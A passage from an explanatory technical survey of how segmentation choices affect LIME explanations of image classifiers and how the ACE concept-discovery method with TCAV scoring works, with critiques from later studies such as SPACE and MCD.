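LIME's coefficient for a patch estimates how much hiding that patch lowers the score, so it depends on where the patch's borders are. Suppose that hiding the dog's ear lowers the "dog" score by 0.3, hiding the piece of sofa beside it raises the score by 0.3, and the two effects add up. If the ear and the sofa are separate patches, their coefficients are 0.3 and −0.3. If they form one patch, its coefficient is 0. The zero is correct for the ear and the sofa together, but a reader who thinks of the patch as "the ear" would conclude that the classifier ignores ears.

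The choice of segmentation algorithm affects LIME's explanations. In 2019, Schallner and colleagues explained a network that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells. They marked the relevant area by hand in 85 correctly classified images of infected cells and compared it with LIME's top superpixel. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.52 for quickshift with default settings, 0.89 for quickshift with tuned settings, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact Watershed, an algorithm that treats the image as a landscape and floods it from chosen points. But the team had tuned the settings to maximise this same overlap. The overlap also measures agreement with a person, so it is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

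Many researchers still treat the segmentation as a fixed first step. *MOXIE* (2026), a method for explaining classifiers of biomedical images, searches for sets of segments that keep the classifier's prediction while showing as little of the image as possible. It returns several such sets so users can see what happens as more of the image is shown. Each of the four segmentation algorithms tested with it gave a different trade-off between the two goals.

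### Invoices, budgets and forms

Scanned documents are a hard case for superpixels because a page is mostly black marks on white paper, and its structure comes from layout rather than colour. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues tested LIME on such pages in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026). They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to classify pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They then used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused.

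The team varied only how LIME divided the image into regions. Besides quickshift and SLIC, they tried the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around text, a 4 by 4 grid, and combinations of text boxes with grids of various sizes. They hid regions by turning them black. They ran LIME with between 100 and 8,000 samples and measured four things.

- Consistency is the rank correlation between the explanations from repeated runs with new random samples. It is 1 if every run ranks the regions in the same order.
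- Fit (R²) is the share of the variation in the network's scores that LIME's linear surrogate reproduces.
- Insertion starts with a fully masked page, restores the regions from most to least important, and averages the network's score along the way. Higher is better.
- Deletion starts with the complete page and masks the regions in the same order. Lower is better.

| Regions | Consistency | Fit (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
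|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |

These figures are from the paper's results table. Its discussion gives the grid's deletion score as 0.389 and swaps the deletion scores of quickshift and SLIC.

Text boxes did better than superpixels on all four measures. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to regions that match the structure of the page, but some of the gain comes from having fewer regions. The grid cuts through words and tables, yet it had the highest consistency of all. It has only 16 regions, and 16 coefficients are much easier to estimate than a hundred. When the space around the text boxes was divided with a 4 by 4 grid, consistency was 0.843. With a 30 by 10 grid, consistency was only 0.615, well below SLIC, although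 the text boxes were still intact.

The number of parts doesn't fully explain the differences in score, because text boxes did better than the grid on both insertion and deletion. But text boxes leave the rest of the page out of the explanation, which may account for part of their advantage. When the team added the rest of the page as one extra region, insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rose from 0.031 to 0.359.

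Quickshift's low deletion score is also misleading. Its insertion score is almost as low, so the network had little confidence in its original answer whether the team was masking the page or restoring it. A likely reason is that scattered black patches make a page unrecognisable, whatever order they appear in.

Earlier research had found that many RVL-CDIP documents carry identification codes specific to their category, and that networks often rely on these codes instead of the content. Telnoff and colleagues examined the explanations of 60 documents by hand. The text-box version of LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. The SLIC version ranked it among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71st. An analyst who looked at the top five regions, as LIME users normally do, would have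 missed the shortcut in those 10 documents.

One example shows why. The code is small, so SLIC merges it with the surrounding paper, which dilutes the code's importance. In another example, SLIC splits the code among several superpixels, but they still receive noticeable weight because the network depends so heavily on the code.

The sample is small: the usual 95% interval for 5 out of 15 runs from about 12% to 62%. The comparison also starts from documents where the text boxes had succeeded, and the paper doesn't count documents where SLIC ranked the code highly and the text boxes did not. Erasing the code from each of the 60 documents and recording the change in the score would show which ranking was right more often. Still, changing only the segmentation moved the same region from rank 1 to rank 39, which is a large discrepancy.

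### Forty-nine regions each

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) lets us separate the effect of the regions' shape from the effect of their number. It compares a 7 by 7 grid with SLIC superpixels grown from 49 centres, which holds the number fixed. Pihlgren and Främling took apart several explanation methods that hide regions, including LIME and Shapley values, and recombined the components into more than 300 pipelines. They tested these on three networks with 1,000 ordinary photographs, which took nearly a billion runs of the networks.

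Their measure is the difference between two averages. If we hide the least important pixels first, the network's score should stay high, and if we hide the most important ones first, it should drop quickly. Subtracting the second average score from the first gives a single number, which is higher for better explanations. For LIME's formula, averaged over all the ways of sampling, the results in percent were:

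| Regions | One value per region | Smoothed value per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 grid | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| SLIC | 17.4 | 18.2 |

SLIC beat the grid here, the reverse of the consistency result on documents. In photographs, a patch of uniform colour is often a piece of one object, so SLIC's region shapes help when both methods use the same number of regions. When each region had one value, the choice of formula for computing the attributions, the subject of most papers in this area, had less effect than the choice of segmentation. In that case, among the four formulas that the team tested with both random and systematic sampling, switching from the grid to SLIC gained 2.2 to 2.9 points, while switching formulas changed the result by at most 1.2. With smoothed values, the two choices mattered about equally, since SLIC gained 1.0 to 1.6 points and switching formulas changed the result by up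 to 1.3.

That comparison averages over sample sizes, which hides an important exception. With 50 random samples, LIME's formula scored 6.8, while a simple average of the scores with each region visible reached 16.0. LIME was fitting 49 coefficients and a constant to 50 samples, so it could match their quirks exactly. LIME scored 24.1 with 400 samples and 25.8 with several thousand, so the number of samples mattered more than the segmentation.

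The smoothed values in the last column give each pixel its own value and improved the score, which seems to contradict the case against single pixels. But they come from hiding regions with soft edges, so that each region fades to the replacement colour towards its centre. A pixel's value is the average of nearby regions' values, weighted by how strongly each region's mask affects the pixel. If two neighbouring regions have values of 0.6 and 0.2, a pixel on the border between them gets 0.4, and one that the first mask affects three times as strongly as the second gets 0.5.

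This procedure never hides a pixel on its own. Its 50,176 values are interpolated smoothly from 49 measurements, so they contain no information about any single pixel beyond its position relative to the regions. The improvement probably comes from breaking ties. When all the pixels in a region have the same value, the test hides them in an arbitrary order. Smoothing gives them a more sensible order, for example by ranking the side of a region next to an important neighbour above the opposite side.

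Pihlgren and Främling themselves question whether a higher score makes an explanation more useful to people, and whether the measure can fairly compare coarse maps with detailed ones. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) studies a related task, selecting just enough of an image to preserve the prediction. In its experiments on six datasets, measures based on superpixels worked better than measures based on pixels.

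### Patches that stay visible when hidden

Good superpixel borders are of little use if the replacement colour doesn't remove the information inside them. Sokol and Flach tested this with a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 84%. They divided it into 11 superpixels and hid all but one. With black as the replacement, the probability fell to 15%. With a different random colour for each patch, it fell to 56%, probably because the edges between patches still outlined the dog. With each patch's mean colour, which is LIME's default, the probability was still 78%, so the network could recognise the dog from the mosaic of coloured patches.

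They then repeated the test on a larger set of photographs, using SLIC to divide each one into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 superpixels. They hid a growing number of superpixels at random and measured how much the network's probability for its original answer changed. They tried 11 colouring schemes, including black, white, bright colours and several kinds of random colour. The mean colour consistently changed the prediction least, and the difference between it and the other schemes grew as the superpixels became smaller. The other schemes gave almost the same results on average, even those that left the borders between patches visible.

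Sokol and Flach conclude that LIME users should avoid the mean colour. The evidence is strong, but the test can't show that black is a good replacement, because the network may also be reacting to the unfamiliar black shapes. Colours with similar average effects can still affect individual images differently. A blue patch might have little effect on a photograph of the sea and a large effect on one of a kitchen.

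They also question a famous example from the paper that introduced LIME, in which explanations showed people that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. The mean colour of a patch of snow is off-white, which still looks like snow, so filling the patch with it may barely change the prediction. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the weights in that example. However, the fault should make LIME underestimate the importance of snow, so it doesn't explain why LIME would highlight snow that the classifier ignored.

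### Regions drawn by hand

People can correct the borders when an algorithm puts them in the wrong place. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a tool that lets users outline an area or upload a prepared outline. The tool then divides the inside and the outside into superpixels separately, so that no superpixel crosses the line. Users can also divide the inside more finely than the outside.

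The team tested LIMEcraft's stability by adding random noise to ten images of handwritten digits. When the noise was strong, LIME's explanations changed more than LIMEcraft's. The test design partly guaranteed this, because LIMEcraft's outline stayed fixed while LIME had to segment each noisy image again. In a survey of 20 people, LIMEcraft got better ratings than LIME on every question, and participants particularly liked choosing their own superpixels. These results suggest that LIMEcraft's explanations are more stable and more plausible, but neither test measured whether they matched the classifier more closely.

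LIMEcraft also lets users test the classifier more directly, by recolouring, enlarging, moving or removing the outlined area and seeing the new prediction. The team tried this on a photograph of a mole, using a network that was right about 65% of the time. The network first gave "melanocytic nevus", an ordinary mole, a probability of 54.8%. After the team recoloured the mole, the network gave 99.8% to a different benign condition. After they removed the hairs from the photograph, the probability of an ordinary mole fell to 33.5% and melanoma became the most likely answer. A heatmap highlighting the mole could not have shown how much its colour mattered. However, each edit tests only one change to one photograph, and the survey's participants disagreed about whether editing made weaknesses easier to find.

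Hand-drawn regions also depend on what the user suspects. Hryniewska and colleagues warn that a person who doesn't notice a lesion won't mark it. Similarly, someone who didn't know about the identification-code shortcut in the scanned documents would probably outline an invoice's tables and headings rather than the code. The text-recognition software drew a box around the code because it does this for all the text it finds.

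### Regions from Segment Anything

A second network can also supply object-shaped regions. Segment Anything is a large network that outlines the objects in a photograph and often their parts. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses these outlines in a version of LIME called DSEG-LIME. The method discards regions smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree that places parts under objects, such as a windscreen under a car. It then gives any unassigned pixels to the nearest region and runs LIME on the top level of the tree. In an optional second round, it splits the most important objects into their parts and runs LIME again.

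The team explained a network called EfficientNetB4 on 100 images, with about 21 regions per image. They adjusted four older algorithms to produce similar numbers of regions, so fewer parts can't explain the differences. An explanation consisted of up to three top regions. The team also asked 87 people to rate explanations of 20 of the images from 1 to 5. These are the results with standard LIME:

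| Regions | Hiding the explanation changes the prediction (of 100 images) | Showing only the explanation keeps the prediction (of 100) | Incremental deletion (lower is better) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 1.12 | 4.16 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 1.49 | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.81 | 3.01 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.79 | 2.59 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.57 | 1.99 |

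Felzenszwalb is an older algorithm that joins similar neighbouring pixels. Incremental deletion hides the regions from most to least important until the network's prediction changes, and adds up the network's confidence across the steps.

Participants preferred the explanations based on Segment Anything, giving them 60% of all the top ratings. These ratings are evidence only that the explanations are plausible, because participants were judging which picture best explained a label such as "airplane", and a cleanly outlined airplane would get the top rating whichever parts of the image the network had used.

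The other columns measure faithfulness, and their results conflict. Hiding the explanation changed the prediction far more often with Segment Anything than with any other algorithm. Showing only the explanation worked about as well with SLIC as with Segment Anything, and slightly better with Watershed. On incremental deletion, where lower scores are better, Segment Anything did worse than SLIC with standard LIME. It did better with three modified versions of LIME, scoring between 0.44 and 0.50 while SLIC stayed at about 0.81.

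The large difference in the first column may mostly reflect the size of the objects. LIME can hide a whole dog if the dog is a single region, but if SLIC has cut it into six pieces, hiding the top three leaves half the dog visible. The second round of DSEG-LIME, which split the top objects into parts, supports this reading. The number of predictions that changed fell from 72 to 45, close to SLIC's 39. The number that survived fell from 77 to 63, below SLIC's 74.

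Photographs with one obvious object also make the test easy. A method that always picked the most eye-catching object, without running the classifier, might do well, and the study doesn't include such a control. So the regions from Segment Anything probably improve faithfulness when the classifier responds to whole objects, but the evidence is weaker when it responds to parts of objects.

Parts can still be more informative. In one image, the network classified a cross between a horse and a zebra as a zebra. The first round highlighted the whole animal, which explains little. The second highlighted areas with zebra-like stripes.

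Segment Anything can also fail completely. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, it returned the entire image as one region, which left LIME nothing to compare, while SLIC still produced usable patches. Knab and colleagues expect similar problems wherever finding the right regions takes specialist knowledge. A deeper limitation is that Segment Anything draws its outlines from what it has learned, without using the classifier. If a classifier relies on the texture where an animal meets the grass, regions that cover whole objects will not isolate that texture.

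### Regions from the classifier's own activations

*Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) addresses this by deriving the regions from the classifier itself. The method takes the activations from several layers and stretches each layer's map to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a long list of activations. It rescales the layers so that those with the most activations per pixel don't dominate, then groups the pixels with k-means, as SLIC does, but by activations instead of colour and position. Pixels that the network processes in similar ways end up in the same region.

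The results can differ strikingly from what a person would draw. In a photograph of a car with a person in front of it, several networks produced a region that contained both the person and the wheels. The networks had learned to recognise ten classes, none of them people, and the team takes the lack of a separate region for the person as a sign that the person was irrelevant to the networks. But the person did get a separate region when the team used ten clusters instead of five, or included activations from earlier layers. K-means also starts from random centres, so the borders shift somewhat between runs.

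The team used the regions to simplify pixel heatmaps by averaging the values within each region, and compared this with averaging over SLIC superpixels. One test hid the least important regions first and measured how well the network's score held up. For layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score back through the network, the result rose from 25.1 to 69.3 with SLIC and to 61.3 with the activation-based regions. Neither kind of region helped integrated gradients. The two kinds scored similarly overall, so this test is no evidence that regions from the network's activations make explanations more faithful than SLIC superpixels do.

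Boubekki and colleagues suspect that the test is at fault. They searched for the order of hiding regions that would give the best possible score, and for one photograph of a bird, the best order began by hiding the bird. The network could still recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. An explanation that ranked the bird as the least important part of the image would therefore have scored very well.

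A second test measured how often a box around the highlighted area overlapped a hand-drawn box around a bird by at least 70%. Activation-based regions raised this rate for all five heatmap methods on the main network, by between 2.4 and 21.1 percentage points, while SLIC helped little or made it worse. When only 30% overlap was required, activation-based regions lowered the rate for three of the five methods. The test shows that the regions trace birds well but, as with the malaria parasites, it compares the highlighted area with where a person thinks the evidence is.

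Regions like these could fit the classifier better than any others, but a reader has to be able to name them, and "person and wheels" is an awkward feature. They also have to keep their meaning from one photograph to the next. Superpixels from SLIC or quickshift do not, because the algorithm segments each image separately, so the twelfth patch of one photograph is unrelated to the twelfth patch of another. Boubekki and colleagues pooled the activations from all the training photographs of birds and sorted them into ten clusters. One cluster contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes from many birds, and in one photograph it also included a watermark.

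## Clustering superpixels into concepts with ACE, and where it breaks

Superpixels from different photographs are unrelated until someone sorts them into kinds. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method that automates this sorting. ACE divides many photographs of one class into superpixels, groups those that a network processes in similar ways, and scores each group by how much it affects the network's prediction of that class. If this works, the groups are features such as "wheel" or "police logo" that mean the same thing in every photograph.

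ACE builds on TCAV, which tests concepts that users illustrate with example images. Users won't test a concept they don't suspect, and regions drawn by hand have the same weakness. According to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), researchers had already looked for concepts by clustering a network's embeddings, and ACE improved on this by first cutting the images into segments of several sizes.

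### From 50 photographs to 25 clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a network that recognises the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They picked 100 classes at random and ran the same steps for each.

1. ACE takes 50 training photographs of the class.
2. SLIC divides each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts of objects and textures. This gives 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 in total.
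3. ACE pads each segment with grey and resizes it to the network's input size.
4. The network processes each padded segment, and ACE records the activations at one late layer. The team chose this layer as a compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects.
5. K-means sorts the 7,250 lists of activations into 25 clusters.
6. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and discards the others, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain.
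7. A filter removes clusters that seem too rare to matter.
8. TCAV scores each remaining cluster, which now counts as a concept.

A cluster passes the filter in step 7 if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter of the photographs and outnumber the photographs, or if there are more than twice as many segments as photographs. The last two conditions must refer to the cluster's size before step 6, since the 40 segments left after that step can't outnumber 50 photographs. The filter keeps a cluster of asphalt, which appears under almost every police van, and removes a cluster of grass from a single photograph.

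The results for many classes were what people would expect. For example, the lettering on a police van was important, but the asphalt was not. For basketball, however, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The team checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48. ACE did the sorting that someone with dozens of heatmaps would have to do by hand.

### The TCAV score

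TCAV represents a concept as a direction in the activation space of one network layer. To find this direction, it runs examples of the concept and random images through the network up to that layer, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept activation vector v. Moving an image's activations along v makes them more like the activations of the concept's examples.

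Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity of a class to a concept, for one photograph x, as

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations, h is the function that turns them into the raw score for the class, and ∇h is the rate at which the score changes with each activation. S(x) is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which this happens:

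TCAV = (number of photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of photographs)

For example, suppose the layer has two activations and the vector for "striped" is v = (0.6, 0.8). A zebra photograph with gradient (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so it counts toward the score. One with gradient (1, −1) has a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so it doesn't. If 40 of 50 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 40/50 = 0.8.

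A concept's score doesn't reflect the size of its effect. A concept that raises the class score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets 1.0, while one that raises it a lot in 45 photographs and lowers it slightly in 5 gets only 0.9. So when ACE ranks jerseys above the ball, a step towards jerseys raises the basketball score in more photographs than a step towards the ball does. The ball could still have a larger effect in most photographs.

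A random set of images also produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. The repetition is needed because a meaningless vector can score far from 0.5 in a single run. *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) reports a concept that failed the test with an average of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a standard deviation that large means that nearly every score was close to 0 or 1, and a single run might have made the concept look decisive.

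TCAV can also give a high score to a concept the network doesn't use, if that concept appears alongside one it does. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a dataset in which vertical bars are red and horizontal bars are green. Even if a network has learned only the orientation, the concept "red" gets a high score for the vertical class. If the examples of red come from this dataset, they are all vertical too, so the vector for "red" also points towards "vertical". Recolouring the bars and running the network again would reveal the mistake. ACE partly avoids this problem because it cuts a jersey out of the photograph without the ball, but it can't separate two things that always share a segment.

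### Thirty people and an odd one out

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted concepts to be coherent, meaningful and important, and they tested each property separately.

In a test of coherence, 30 people looked at six images at a time and tried to pick the one that did not belong. Each person answered 15 questions about ACE's concepts and 15 about concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. They got 99% right for ACE and 97% for the hand-labelled concepts. Guessing would have given 17%. The gap is about a third of a question per person, and with both scores so close to 100%, the test can't show which set was more coherent.

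The result shows that ACE's clusters contain images that look alike to people, which single pixels and unsorted superpixels could not provide. Keeping only the 40 segments nearest each centre probably helped. But the result does not show whether the network uses the concepts. A cluster of blue sky would easily pass the same test even if the network ignored the sky when it recognised airliners, and so would a cluster that someone sorted by hand without running the network.

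A second questionnaire tested whether people found the concepts meaningful. Each of its 15 questions showed four segments from one concept beside four random segments from the same class, and 30 people chose the more meaningful set. They picked ACE's concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77% gave one of the two most common words.

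Agreeing on a name for a concept is a harder test of interpretability than spotting an odd image, and the result is much weaker. In one question, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". If all 30 participants answered, two picked at random would have agreed only about 46% of the time. The difference matters because a photograph of someone's back shows a person but no face, so readers who understood the concept differently would disagree about whether to expect it there.

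*ConEx* (2026) tests whether different people describe the same concept similarly, and whether they describe different concepts in a class differently. Its 58 participants described each concept they recognised in one or two words, and the paper compares the descriptions numerically, so near-synonyms count as close. The original ACE questionnaire could not detect duplicate concepts, because if three clusters all showed the sea, participants could agree on the word "ocean" for each of them.

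### Removing concepts and stitching them together

To test the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new photographs from the same 100 classes, segmented them in the same way and assigned each segment to the most similar concept. They then removed concepts from the photographs, starting with the highest TCAV scores. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly before. Showing the network only the top five concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy. For comparison, the team also tried random and reverse orders.

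Unlike the questionnaires, this test involves the network's predictions, so it provides some evidence that the concepts are faithful. But it counts the concepts removed without accounting for their size. Removing five clusters that together cover a whole police van will ruin the prediction, much as hiding a whole dog did in the tests with Segment Anything. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They also replaced the grey patches with a filling technique that produces fairly realistic images.

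On ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell faster with Vielhaben and colleagues' method than with ACE. ACE was at a disadvantage because it ranks concepts once for the whole class, whereas the other methods could rank them separately for each photograph. Vielhaben and colleagues also point out that treating the whole object as one concept would produce the steepest possible fall, but would be no more informative than a heatmap. A higher score therefore doesn't guarantee a better explanation, even with pixels on the axis.

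In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 collages for each class by pasting examples of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on blank images. The network classified more than 80% of the collages correctly for 20 of the classes, including zebras, and more than 40% correctly for over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time (the paper misprints this as 0.001%).

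So a few patches of zebra hide are often enough for this network to classify an image as "zebra", without legs, a head or a body in the right arrangement. Jerseys were similarly enough for "basketball", which supports the surprising result about that class and doesn't depend on TCAV's way of counting. However, the experiment only shows that the concepts are sufficient in a collage, and the network may rely on other things in a complete photograph. It also had no control, such as collages of four less important concepts or four random segments, to show how much of the success came from ACE's choice of concepts. Some of the coarser segments may have contained most of the object anyway.

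### Cutting out and enlarging the segments

ACE's first weak point is its use of SLIC, which segments images without using the network. Vielhaben and colleagues object that these segments need not correspond to anything the network treats as a unit. Clustering only groups the existing segments, so if no segment isolates the cue that the network uses, no cluster will either. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE finds only concepts made of groups of pixels, which rules out cues like the sepia tone. They also suggest adjusting the segment sizes to each class, since a natural landscape may contain fewer concepts than a city.

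ACE then enlarges each segment to fill the network's input. If we divide a photograph into n equal squares, each square's width must grow by a factor of √n, which is about 4 for 15 segments and 9 for 80. The same fur can therefore reach the network at very different magnifications.

Resizing segments to the same size can be useful in everyday photographs. ACE put two car windows into the same concept even though one was twice as large as the other, and most people would do the same. But on a machine part, a small hole may be intentional while a larger one is a defect, and the two could look identical after resizing. Resizing also ignores a segment's proportions, so it can stretch a shape so much that the network no longer processes it normally.

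The grey padding is also a problem, because few networks are trained on grey-framed fragments. Fel notes that the fill colour can bias ACE's concepts, and Sauter and colleagues saw this when they explained networks that detect skin cancer. The networks responded to the outline of the cut-out segment as if it were a sign of cancer. The resulting concepts looked random, and some TCAV scores favoured the wrong class.

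TCAV can make this error worse. ACE compares padded, enlarged segments with random complete photographs, so the linear classifier can tell the two sets apart partly by the grey frame and the magnification, which have nothing to do with the concept. In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) call this comparison flawed because it risks measuring the importance of the padding instead of the concept.

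Suppose the vector v is the sum of two parts, one pointing towards the concept and the other towards grey-framed fragments in general. If the first part contributes 0.3 to the sensitivity and the second contributes −0.5, the total is −0.2. If the total is negative in every photograph, the concept gets a TCAV score of 0, even though a step towards the concept alone would raise the class score every time.

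### Sorting and filtering the clusters

K-means assigns every segment to one of 25 clusters, so it must split some patterns if the class contains fewer than 25 distinct ones and merge some if it contains more. Sauter and colleagues got duplicate concepts with too many clusters and hard-to-interpret mixtures with too few, so they found a suitable number by trial and error. Posada-Moreno and colleagues add that k-means tends to produce compact, roughly spherical clusters and handles groups of different density badly.

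Clustering may not be the weakest step, though. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) applied a version of k-means directly to a layer's activations, without cutting out and enlarging segments. For the class "grasshopper", it found groups that were easy to label, such as antennae and eyes. This is only one example, but it suggests that k-means can produce readable concepts when its input is sound.

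The filters also depend on thresholds that people chose, and Vielhaben and colleagues criticise ACE for relying on several such rules of thumb. The rules favour patterns that occur in many photographs, so they can discard an important shortcut that occurs in only a few. Suppose that 10 of the 50 horse photographs carry a copyright mark, and that the network relies entirely on the mark whenever it is present. If the mark falls in one segment in each of the three divisions, it supplies 30 segments from a fifth of the photographs. Even if k-means puts exactly those 30 segments in one cluster, the cluster fails all three conditions. ACE would delete it before TCAV scored it, so the user would never see it.

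Looser thresholds would keep the copyright mark, but they would also keep the grass from a single photograph. Filtering by frequency can't separate the two because they differ in their effect on the network, which ACE measures only after filtering.

### Duplicates and jumbles

Ghorbani and colleagues list two main drawbacks of ACE, one of which is that it can return duplicate concepts. It returned separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores. They don't know whether the network represents the three differently or whether ACE should have merged them. Duplicates do less harm in ACE than in LIME, where redundant parts split the importance between them. TCAV scores each concept separately, so dividing the sea into three concepts doesn't lower its score. But the three concepts take up three places in the list, and most people will read only the top few.

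The other drawback is that some clusters make no sense to people. This can happen because the segments or the clustering are poor, or because images that the network processes in similar ways may not look alike to us. Ghorbani and colleagues report that such cases are rare and that, in the 100 classes they examined, no incoherent concept was among the five most important.

That is reassuring for someone who reads only the top five concepts, but it is weaker evidence that the network has no important concepts that people can't interpret. If a cluster is incoherent to the network too, its activations are scattered and different training runs give different concept vectors, so it is likely to fail TCAV's significance test. The scoring step would then rank incoherent clusters low even if they contained pieces of something important. The team also judged incoherence by its own impression.

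Vielhaben and colleagues expect the mismatch to be common, because networks probably don't rely entirely on features that people would choose. They warn that forcing discovered concepts to look familiar can make a network appear more interpretable than it is, since such concepts would be more plausible but less faithful.

### Cracks, nuts and castings

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested ACE on images from factory quality control, where defects are often small and their size matters. They also proposed a replacement, SPACE, which changes most of ACE's steps. SPACE cuts each image into equal squares and keeps the tenth that a Grad-CAM heatmap marks as most important. It then fills the network's input by repeating each square like a tile, so the squares keep their original size. A different clustering algorithm determines the number of clusters, and TCAV compares the concepts with random squares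 prepared in the same way.

The first dataset had 20,000 photographs of cracked concrete and 20,000 of intact concrete. The team ran ACE three times, with different segment sizes, on a network that classified 99.9% of the photographs correctly. About 80% of the concepts ACE returned showed intact concrete, and only 20% showed cracks. No concept scored above 0.61, and most of those with cracks scored close to 0. SPACE returned one concept in each of two runs. Both showed cracks and scored 1.0.

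The low scores are stronger evidence against ACE than the share of concepts showing normal concrete. These photographs contain little except concrete and cracks, so a network with 99.9% accuracy must be using the cracks. A TCAV score of 0 would mean that moving the activations towards "crack" lowers the network's output for "cracked" in every photograph, which is hard to believe. Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute the low scores to the segmentation, padding and resizing. The calculation with the two-part vector shows how padding alone could produce such a score.

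The figure of 80% depends heavily on the settings. In a larger comparison, the team trained three types of network ten times each and ran ACE with its original combination of 15, 50 and 80 segments. They looked at each concept and judged whether it showed the defect that defines the class. The averages, in percent, were:

| Images and network | ACE, original segment sizes | SPACE, range over grid sizes |
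|---|---|---|
| Cracked concrete, DenseNet-121 | 45 | 94–100 |
| Cracked concrete, ResNet-18 | 63 | 86–89 |
| Cracked concrete, VGG-16 | 83 | 87–95 |
| Stained metal nuts, DenseNet-121 | 36 | 43–100 |
| Stained metal nuts, ResNet-18 | 23 | 70–100 |
| Stained metal nuts, VGG-16 | 37 | 57–100 |
| Stained leather, DenseNet-121 | 9 | 53–100 |
| Stained leather, ResNet-18 | 11 | 13–45 |
| Stained leather, VGG-16 | 11 | 38–58 |

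With VGG-16, the type of network in the three example runs, 83% of ACE's concepts showed cracks. This fell to 23% with 200 small segments instead of the original sizes. For the metal nuts, about half of ACE's valid concepts were meaningful according to the paper's discussion, but its detailed results give the 23% to 37% in the table.

SPACE did better in every row, though the measure favours methods that return few concepts. On the metal nuts, SPACE with a 5 by 5 grid returned one concept, which showed a stain, and so scored 100%. ACE returned about ten concepts, of which two to four showed stains, so a user would still have found the stains, but among many irrelevant ones. Before forming concepts, SPACE also discards squares that Grad-CAM rates as unimportant, which removes most of the plain background.

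The comparison also calls for caution because the team was judging its own method against a rival, and did so by eye. The team judged concepts by what the network should use, which may differ from what it does use. A concept that looks wrong to an inspector may therefore accurately describe a flaw in the network.

The third dataset shows this clearly. It came from a manufacturer, with 139 images of sound metal castings and 141 of defective ones, most with tiny holes called pinholes. The network classified the test images perfectly. SPACE found concepts that showed pinholes, but it also found a yellow line along an edge and some letters on the back of the part, both with high scores. According to a specialist, the defective parts had come from a different mould with a slightly different shape and different letters, so the network had learned to recognise the mould as well as the defect.

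The yellow line and the letters were the most valuable thing the explanation produced, because the team learned from them that the network might fail on parts from other moulds. They are not defects, so they would have counted as failures by the standard used for the nuts and the concrete.

ACE did worse on the castings. None of its concepts isolated the pinholes, perhaps because large segments contain mostly surrounding metal and small ones need extreme enlargement. It did return large segments containing the yellow line and gave them high scores. An engineer using only ACE would therefore have noticed part of the problem but wrongly concluded that the network ignored pinholes.

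### A red square on skin slides

Sauter and colleagues used ACE to look for faults they had planted, so they could check its results against a known answer. They trained small networks on tiles from microscope slides of skin tissue and compared ACE with Guided Grad-CAM, which adds pixel-level detail to a Grad-CAM heatmap.

For one network, every tile that contained a tumour had a small red square added in the corner. The network classified the test tiles perfectly, and ACE returned a concept in which every example showed the red square, so even someone without medical training could see that the network was relying on it. Guided Grad-CAM also highlighted the square, but along with cells that a pathologist might have taken for part of the reason.

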